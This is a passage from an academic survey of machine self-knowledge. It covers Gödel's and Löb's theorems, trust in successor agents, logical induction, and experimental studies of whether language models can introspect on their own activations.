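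Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to decisions. Lloyd defines a decider as a program that answers yes, answers no or never answers. No general method can predict which of these will happen for every decider and every question, and no method can reliably identify the decisions that are predictable. A method that is allowed to make mistakes can keep improving, but it will still sometimes be wrong or return "I don't know".

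As Lloyd concedes, these results assume unlimited time and memory. He therefore adds a deadline, after which silence counts as "no". Anyone can now find out a decision by running the decider until the deadline, so the only question is whether there is a faster way. Lloyd imagines a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question, both numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The entry f(d, k) is decider d's answer to question k. If some method could work out any entry within the deadline, somebody could use it to build a new decider, g, which looks up the entries on the table's diagonal and reverses them:

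g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

Since g also meets the deadline, it has its own row in the table. When g gets its own number as the question, its answer must both match the table's entry and be the opposite of it, which is impossible. So any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions do.

*Free agency and determinism* (2021) restates the result as the claim that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process of making it. This goes further than the proof, which concerns a method that has to work for every decider. A particular decider may be easy to predict. If a program calculates for an hour and then outputs "no" regardless of the result, you can predict its output by reading its last line. A language model could likewise have quick and reliable cues to many of its own future answers.

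### Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove that its proofs are reliable

Similar limits apply to proof. Take a reasoner, F, that accepts a statement only when it can prove it from fixed axioms, which include ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so F can prove things about its own proofs by proving things about numbers. Some notation helps here:

- F ⊢ A means that F proves A, and F ⊬ A means that it doesn't.
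- □A is the arithmetical statement that F proves A.
- ⊥ is a contradiction, such as "0 does not equal 0". F is consistent if it never proves ⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent reasoner of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

If F ⊬ ⊥, then F ⊬ ¬□⊥.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved something more general. F can prove "if I can prove A, then A is true" only when it can prove A anyway:

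If F ⊢ □A → A, then F ⊢ A.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives Löb's theorem from three facts about F. Whenever F proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in F. F proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable in F, then so is B. F also proves that if A is provable in F, then it is provable in F that A is provable in F. Now suppose that F proves □A → A for some statement A.

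1. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct a statement S that F can prove equivalent to "if F proves S, then A". In symbols, S ↔ (□S → A).
2. A proof of S would give F a proof of □S → A. It would also give F a proof of □S, and the two together would give a proof of A. F can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □A.
3. F also proves □A → A, by assumption. It therefore proves □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so F has now proved S.
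5. Having proved S, F can prove that it has done so, which is □S. With step 3, this gives A.

To prove that everything it proves is true, F would have to prove □A → A for every statement A, including ⊥. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem also follows, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

None of this means that F's proofs are unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that provability is always relative to some formal system. A stronger system can prove that F is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, so the same problem arises one level up, much as it does in Smith's tower of processors. A proof of consistency from F would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

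These theorems do not show that a machine is confined to its designers' concepts. F can state its own consistency in the language of arithmetic, but it can't prove it. The warehouse planner had no entry for a wrong label, and its designers could have added one, but Gödel's theorem would still apply to F whatever vocabulary were added.

The theorems also don't explain the mistakes that language models make about themselves. Claude's mistaken claim to have carried the 1, for example, didn't involve an unprovable statement. And because a language model can contradict itself, it isn't obvious that theorems about consistent formal systems apply to what it says.

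### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes practical trouble for a machine meant to improve or replace itself. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the action is safe, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the agent must prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Because the two share their axioms, this claim has the form □A → A, and the agent can prove it only for actions it can already prove safe. It would have to check everything the successor might do, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

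Researchers say an agent "tiles" if it produces similar or better versions of itself that do the same in turn, like a pattern repeating across a floor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls an agent's inability to prove that its successor is trustworthy the Löbian obstacle. An agent could avoid this obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms that it can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

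Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents choose whatever has the best expected outcome instead of looking for proofs. They prove that one of these agents, which settles its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not, say, on the programming language it runs on. Under that condition, any plan that involves self-modification scores the same as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it. But they admit that this agent doesn't really trust its later self, because it leaves that self nothing to decide.

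An agent that makes each choice as it comes has to rely on its other choices, which can go wrong. In one example from Demski and colleagues, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter wipes its memory of the first press. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If the agent believes that it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although always pressing green would have earned more. To prove that an agent of this kind will not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first have to assume that such failures never happen. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones. They describe all their results as sketches.

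Engineers who build self-improving programs mostly do without proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions with the best benchmark scores. These agents avoid the Löbian obstacle only by trusting test results instead of proofs. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score doesn't match its potential for further improvement.

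### Probabilities in place of proofs

A reasoner that uses probabilities can also learn a good deal about its own beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them every day. The probabilities serve as prices for shares in the statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means the program will buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it. If the program kept overlooking a pattern, some trader could profit without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

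The program's own prices form patterns too. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability that it gives to a statement φ on day n. Take any series of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and any range from a to b. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two things about the probability that the inductor assigns, on that same day, to the statement "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b":

- On days when Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the range by more than a small margin, this probability gets closer and closer to 1.
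- On days when Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range by more than that margin, it gets closer and closer to 0.

The margin itself shrinks towards zero. In the long run, then, the inductor has accurate beliefs about what it currently believes.

As a counterpart to the program that does the opposite, Garrabrant and colleagues construct, for each day n, a statement that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below, for example, 80% that day. If the inductor were confident either way, it would be wrong. They prove that its probabilities for such statements converge on 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side of 80% they will fall. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As you become more confident either way, you have more reason to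 change your mind.

The inductor avoids contradiction because its probability ends up within the small margin where the guarantee about its own beliefs doesn't apply. Anyone with enough computing power can later calculate the exact probability and find out whether the statement was true, so on this one question, an outsider with more time can determine the inductor's state more precisely than the inductor could.

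Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a weaker form of the self-trust that F could not have. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a statement a probability of at least 95%, conditional on later giving it more than 95%, except when the statement is paradoxical. The inductor also becomes confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can specify, but it never becomes certain that no proof of any length contains one.

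The guarantees hold only in the long run and for whole series of statements, so they don't cover any particular belief on any particular day. You could set all the program's probabilities to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long it will take for the inductor's probabilities for provable statements to come close to 1, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, and that is impossible. The algorithm also cannot choose what to think about, so it has monitoring without control. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It shows that accurate self-knowledge of this kind is logically possible, but it is no evidence that any working AI system has it.

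### Whether people escape

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem proves "minds cannot be explained as machines". For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, the theorem provides a statement G that amounts to "this machine cannot prove G". The machine can't prove G, but Lucas thinks we can see that G is true, and he concludes that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument works, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities.

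The usual reply is that we can see that G is true only if we know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the machine is consistent, it can't prove G, and a machine with the ordinary axioms of arithmetic can prove this conditional too. To get further than the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent. If the machine is meant to be a model of that person's own mathematical thinking, they have to know that their own thinking is consistent, which is hard to know because people make mistakes in their work.

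They would also have to know which machine they are. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" isn't enough, because you must also know exactly which statements those beliefs include. People who can't say why they chose a pair of stockings may well not know exactly which mathematical statements they believe.

The textbook also casts doubt on whether working through the proof of a Gödel sentence always gives you knowledge of it. The Knower Paradox concerns a statement that is true exactly when you don't know it. If you knew it, it would be true, since nobody can know something false, and so you wouldn't know it. Therefore you don't know it, which makes the statement true. You have now proved it and so, apparently, know it after all. If you keep classical logic and the rule that known statements are true, you have to give up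 the assumption that a competent proof always brings knowledge, and Lucas's argument needs a very similar one.

Critics have long made a related point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes that Lucas has an inferior kind of mind. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply that shares its title and journal with Lucas's article, compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

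A perfectly logical person might even be in the same position as F. Suppose that your mathematical beliefs are consistent with ordinary arithmetic and that a program could determine which statements they include. Löb's theorem then applies to everything that follows from them. If your beliefs imply the statement "my beliefs do not imply that 1 + 1 = 3", then they also imply that 1 + 1 = 3. Real people believe such things about themselves all the time without harm, probably because they trust their reasoning on its past record instead of waiting for a proof, and a machine can do the same.

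## Does a model know anything about itself that an observer could not work out?

Researchers can only find out how much a particular language model knows about itself by testing it. A model can describe itself accurately without saying anything a well-informed observer couldn't, so most experiments compare the two. The observer gets the same evidence, usually the prompt and the reply, and answers the same question about the model. A self-report is evidence of privileged access only if it is more accurate than the observer's answer.

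The result depends heavily on which observer the model is compared with. Song and colleagues argue for a strict definition of introspection, under which the observer can be any third party that uses no more computation than the model. No experiment can test every such observer, so researchers pick a different model, a near copy of the same model, or a small program that reads only the words of the prompt. A model can beat a weak observer without knowing anything private, and some of the best-known positive results look much less impressive against a stronger one.

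### Predicting one's own answers

The most influential positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now well out of date. It asked them hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply would be if someone asked them to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the". The models had to answer without writing out the reply or any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the real prompt in a separate conversation and compared the reply with the prediction.

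At first the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether a model's knowledge about itself came only from training examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If it did, the two models should have predicted that behaviour equally well. But Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the models' roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at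 about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

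Binder and colleagues reported that the models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when the reply would have been long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which matters far more to users than the second character of a reply. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve the models' scores on most other tests of self-knowledge. The much newer models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were similarly poor at identifying their own tendencies.

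### Near twins as observers

GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two models are different. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself best even if it has no private information. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included pairs of nearly identical models, such as two copies trained from different random starting points. They tested 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and gave them no special training.

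One test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one small way that makes one of them ungrammatical. Researchers can find out which sentence a model prefers by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences or by asking it which is better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

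Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models have privileged access to their own probabilities. The models did well both when asked for their preferences and when judged by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two never went above 0.25, and a model's stated preferences matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. The result was the same when models had to choose the better next word, even in random sequences of words. Privileged access should have been easiest to detect in those sequences, because they had no right answer that would have made all the models agree.

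These results are consistent with Binder's, since Binder's models also did poorly before training. But they raise the possibility that the advantage Binder found came partly from comparing different models. Repeating Binder's training with a nearly identical model as the observer would test this.

### Guessing the temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan tested models on sampling temperature because people have nothing like it, so a model could not pass by imitating human reports. When they asked Google's Gemini about its temperature, it usually answered that it had no such setting, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. It did better in the elephant test described earlier, where it could judge from a sentence it had written. They did not try to measure how often this works.

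In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues tested whether four newer models could report their own sampling temperature, which was set between 0 and 2. Each prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no style specified. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were judging by the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined.

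The researchers then showed the prompts and sentences to other models, which judged the temperature as well as the model that had written the sentence, but no model beat chance. The experiment refutes the claim that these models can reliably tell their own temperature, but it is a weak test of whether they have privileged access to anything else. Temperature is applied only after the network has computed its activations, so a model could find evidence of it only in the text, and a test of access to the activations themselves would be fairer.

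### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted a technique from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models short first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. If *h* is the list of activations that a sentence produces and *w* is a list of weights, the sentence's score is

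s = w · h,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers labelled high scores 1 and low scores 0. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels, and then had to predict the label of a new sentence. Nobody told it what the labels meant.

The models improved with more examples. They did best when the researchers had chosen *w* to separate moral sentences from immoral ones, less well when *w* had no obvious meaning, and worst when the activations hardly varied along *w*. In every case they fell well short of what a perfect readout of the activations could have achieved. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activity, and called that part a "metacognitive space".

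Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied a more complicated internal state. Suppose a prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital of France. Both Paris and New York may be active while the model reasons about its reply. To measure how active each one is, the researchers copied activations from this reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where they replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked which city the model wrote about. They call the share of copied activations that brought up a given city its belief dominance. A "belief" here is a representation that guides the reply, whether or not the model treats it as true. The measure seems to capture something real, because comparing the two scores predicted the model's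 final answer in 90% of cases.

The researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label new ones. Llama and Gemma were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also added activations linked to the false answer while Gemma read the question, without changing the text. Gemma then rated that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Activations linked to an unrelated name had little effect.

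### What the prompt gives away

A model may be able to predict a label without consulting its activations, even if a researcher calculated the label from them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model could predict the labels from what the sentences describe, since those labelled 1 describe kind acts and those labelled 0 describe cruel ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, tests this explanation.

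They shuffled the moral labels at random before fitting the weights *w*. The new weights still define a direction in the activations, so a model that could read its own activations should be able to learn it. But the direction no longer corresponds to anything in the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

For the directions without an obvious meaning, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. These numbers are the same wherever the word appears, so they don't reflect anything the model goes on to compute. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

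The test of the belief-dominance study was even harsher. The classifier saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", where Rome was the false answer. It didn't see the question or any sign that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Score to predict | The model itself | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
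| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier could learn from up to half of the study's 900 questions, while the models had 30 examples in their prompt. Even so, most of what the models got right could be worked out from the names alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up on how common a name is, since this affects both how well a model recalls facts about it and how easily a prompt can sway the model. People make a similar inference when a question sounds familiar and they conclude that they must know the answer.

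The models' successes in Li and colleagues' experiment don't show whether a model is reading its activations or the sentence. Models succeed on directions that have a meaning, where the label can be inferred from the text, and fail when the text no longer helps. Li and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed models can monitor every direction, so they would expect failure on a random one, but the successes would still have two possible explanations.

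Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues picked out 356 of 1,000 cases in which Llama's and Gemma's belief-dominance scores disagreed, and had each model predict both its own scores and the other model's. Although both models read the same text, each predicted its own scores more accurately than the other's. This is the best evidence from any of these labelling experiments that a model has an advantage over an outsider. However, the researchers included only cases where Gemma's score was extreme and Llama's was near zero, so a model's tendency to favour certain labels might account for some of the difference.

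The advantage may also have a mundane explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses studies that train models to describe activations, and points out that a model works in its own internal format, while any other model first has to translate. If so, the model does have privileged access, but only because it is the same network, not because it has any special ability to examine itself.

Adding activations doesn't settle the question either, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge. Activations linked to New York may affect the network much as another mention of New York in the prompt would. The model's label would then change because the network is processing different content, with no separate process monitoring that content.

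### Keeping the answer out of the text

A better experiment would hide the target from anyone reading the conversation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* does this by making the model write the same sentence in each of 50 turns. After each turn, the model receives a score, which it is told to maximize. A classifier calculates the score from the model's activations, for example from how positive in sentiment they look. An observer would see only the repeated sentence and the scores, and could not tell what the scores measured. The model could in principle find out by trying different internal states and seeing which ones raised the score.

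The researchers tested four open models. They measured the activations at several depths in each network and also asked the models to judge the sentence, which gave 120 comparisons. In 45 of these, the models moved significantly in the rewarded direction. But the effects were small and inconsistent, and many came from a single model, Qwen3-8B, or from the sentiment task. On that task, the activations also became more positive when the score rewarded negativity and when it was random. A researcher who tested only the condition that rewarded positivity might have mistaken this drift for self-control.

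The paper doesn't claim that models lack privileged access. Success on this task would have been evidence of such access, but failure has several possible explanations. The task requires control as well as monitoring, and a model might detect a state it can't change. Repeating a fixed sentence may also leave little room for the activations to vary, although people in neurofeedback experiments learn to change their brain activity while looking at a fixed picture.

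### Tracing where a report comes from

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks inside the network for the source of a self-report instead of comparing the model with an observer. It requires a report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the report arises from the process it describes.

Researchers trained versions of Qwen3 to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, has to choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other attributes. The researchers set the importance of each attribute at random and trained the model only on choices, without ever stating the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model could not work out random weights from common sense, and it could not look back at its choices.

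In the largest version, which has 32 billion weights, accurate self-reports appeared long after its choices began to match the intended preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. By step 3,000 these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a self-report. Meanwhile, the part of the network on which the preferences depended had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this made the preferences accessible to the network's existing machinery for describing things. In support of this, a smaller version whose self-reports had been poor gave much more accurate ones when they restricted training to its early layers.

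They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports tend to share a source with the choices they describe, and the method doesn't require reading the reports. It can't yet be used to judge an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't share a source with its choices.

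A grounded report can still describe something an observer could work out. The researchers checked the model's reports by calculating its preferences from many of its choices, and an observer could do this too, though not from only the conversation in which the model reports them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the same point about Plunkett's earlier experiment with GPT-4o. These preferences are also lasting traits, so a model might store them in one place and use them both to choose and to report, without monitoring any choice as it makes it.

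### Knowing by simulating

Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation for their result that they call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers might work out that it would say "Fuji", and its later layers might then pick out the "u". Binder and colleagues haven't confirmed that this happens, but it would explain much of what they found, including why predictions changed whenever behaviour changed. It would also explain why long replies were too hard to predict, since the network can't compose a whole film review in a single pass through its layers, and why the trained models gave realistic odds to their second and third most likely answers even though training had shown them only the most likely one.

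Self-simulation gives Llama an advantage over GPT-4o, because GPT-4o cannot run Llama inside itself. But anyone with access to Llama can type in the prompt and read the second character of the reply. This takes about as much computation as self-simulation and is more reliable, as Binder and colleagues admit when they say that the ability has no practical use. Song and colleagues cite Binder's study as evidence of privileged access, but self-simulation doesn't seem to meet their own definition of it.

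*Can LLMs Introspect?* allows for more access but denies that a model must represent its own states to simulate itself. The network produces a word and then finds its second letter, as it could with any word. One could object that people learn about themselves in much the same way. On Evans's account, you find out whether you believe there will be a war by considering whether there will be one, and few philosophers would deny that this teaches you something about yourself.

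A model that can simulate itself has self-knowledge if that means being right about what it thinks or would do. Self-monitoring requires more. In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the meta level receives information about how the object level's work is going, while a simulation supplies only the result. A model could use that result to reject a bad answer before giving it, which would be a useful form of self-control, but it still wouldn't learn how it had arrived at the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict by simulating itself that it would answer 95 to 36 + 59, and still wrongly explain that it had carried the 1.

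## Can a model notice changes inside its own processing?

Researchers who compute a label from a model's activations and ask the model to guess it often find that the label can be guessed from the text alone. Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the activations without changing the text. A person who reads the conversation before the model replies can't tell whether the activations were changed, so a model that can tell has information the reader lacks.

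### How to inject a concept

Lindsey started with 50 random words, including "bread", gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", and recorded the activations in one layer on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same with other words and subtracted the average of those recordings from the "bread" recording. This mostly cancels out whatever the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread. Adding enough of *v* to the activations during an ordinary conversation makes the model start talking about bread, which is some evidence that *v* does represent it.

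The injection itself is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv.

Here *h* is the list of activations that a layer produces for a token, α is the strength of the injection, and *h′* is what the next layer receives instead of *h*. Suppose a token had only two activations, 3 and 1, and *v* was 0.5 and −1. At a strength of 2, the next layer would receive 4 and −1.

A trial has four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and will do so on half of the trials.
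2. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
3. On an injection trial, the researcher adds αv to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. On a control trial, the researcher adds nothing.
4. A second model marks the reply.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. Control trials without an injection are just as important, because a model that always claims to detect something would be right on every injection trial.

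### Four experiments on Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models that Lindsey tested, succeeded on only about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. But none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger before it reacted to them, and even then it claimed to detect only 9 out of 100.

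The models usually reported nothing when a concept was injected weakly, and they stopped answering the question when it was injected too strongly. One reply to an injection of "vegetables" was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". After an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had clearly affected its wording even though it didn't report it.

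Even the correct replies contain claims that nobody can check. One model correctly reported an injected thought about constellations, then described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. Lindsey considers only the detection and the name of the concept verified, and suspects that the models make up much of the rest. The models also need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only two of the 50 replies from the injection trials suggested introspection.

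To test whether an injection makes the model hallucinate the word in its input, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. A judge matched the model's word to one of ten candidates, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. All the models did both tasks well above chance, which means the injected concept was available to them and had not overwritten the sentence. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because earlier research had shown that the middle layers of a network contain representations more abstract than the text. The ability was also fragile, as the Opus models did much worse without an instruction to answer immediately.

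Another experiment tested whether models use such information when nobody asks them to introspect. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in a random answer for it, such as "bread". The model normally called the word an accident, but injecting the same concept beforehand could make it claim the word as its own. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect. The model also invented a reason for having said "bread", much as people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

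The remaining experiment tested control. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations aligned with the aquarium vector. All the models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to, though some trace usually appeared in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In older models, the representation lasted into the final layer, where it could affect the next word. In Opus 4.1, it faded before that layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to mention them. The models in the neurofeedback experiment showed much less control, perhaps because they received only a score and weren't told what to think about.

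### Whether an injection just makes models say yes

The simplest explanation of the detection result is that adding a large vector disturbs the network and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Morris and Plunkett call the general worry causal bypassing, meaning that an intervention may produce an accurate self-report without involving the internal state in question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that they regard the detection question as the best existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of tampering. But a general bias towards "yes" could produce the same result without that connection.

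To check whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Small open models do not pass this test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and also asked it unrelated questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection raised the model's preference for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes the same model's apparent success to a similar shift towards "yes", and *Introspection or entropy?* uses a comparison with factual questions to argue that current open models do not meet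 the conditions for introspection.

Hahami and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with sentence localization. The model reads several numbered sentences, the researchers inject a concept during one of them, and the model must identify that sentence by number. A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't raise the score. The researchers also move the injection through every position in turn, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores no better than chance. With five sentences and the best combination of layer and strength, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 88% of the time and a three-billion-weight Llama about 65%, against 20% for guessing. The 8B model could often locate injections even though it had shown no sign of detecting them when asked directly.

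The best combination overstates how well the models do, however. In another set of tests with ten sentences, the 8B model averaged 16.8% across all the layers and strengths, compared with 10% for guessing. The smallest Llama, with one billion weights, scored 9.6%, and Hahami and colleagues raised this to 60.6% by training it on examples of its own altered processing. The training also raised its average score from 30.2% to 52.2% on a different task, picking the sentence with the stronger injection. They say the training carried over to this task, but guessing would give 50%, and the trained model got every answer right only at its best settings.

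Finding the right sentence may also require less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a model reads nine sentences and identifies which one the researchers altered. A separate linear classifier predicts the altered sentence using only weighted sums of the model's activations at the point where the model will answer. If something so simple can identify the sentence, the injection has left an obvious trace, and the model could use that trace to answer without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The model would still have information that a reader of the text lacks, but it might not be able to report anything else about its own processing.

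### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's detection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so the experiment could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. At its best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 32%. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% and 13% of replies respectively.

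Qwen's claims to detect injected thoughts came partly from a tendency to agree. At many layers, it was as likely to say that a researcher had injected thoughts into *another* model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where it made that mistake less often. Even at one of these, it agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts injected into itself more often than it agreed with either of these statements, so a tendency to agree doesn't fully explain its claims at these layers.

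The result on Llama also depends on how strictly the replies are graded. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes in the same model under Lindsey's stricter standard. Whenever the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, its replies were incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies from their percentages and kept settings at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent.

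The researchers focused on the wrong guesses. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, unrelated to the injected concept. If the models had partly detected the concept, one would expect an injection of "ocean" to produce guesses like "river" or "boat".

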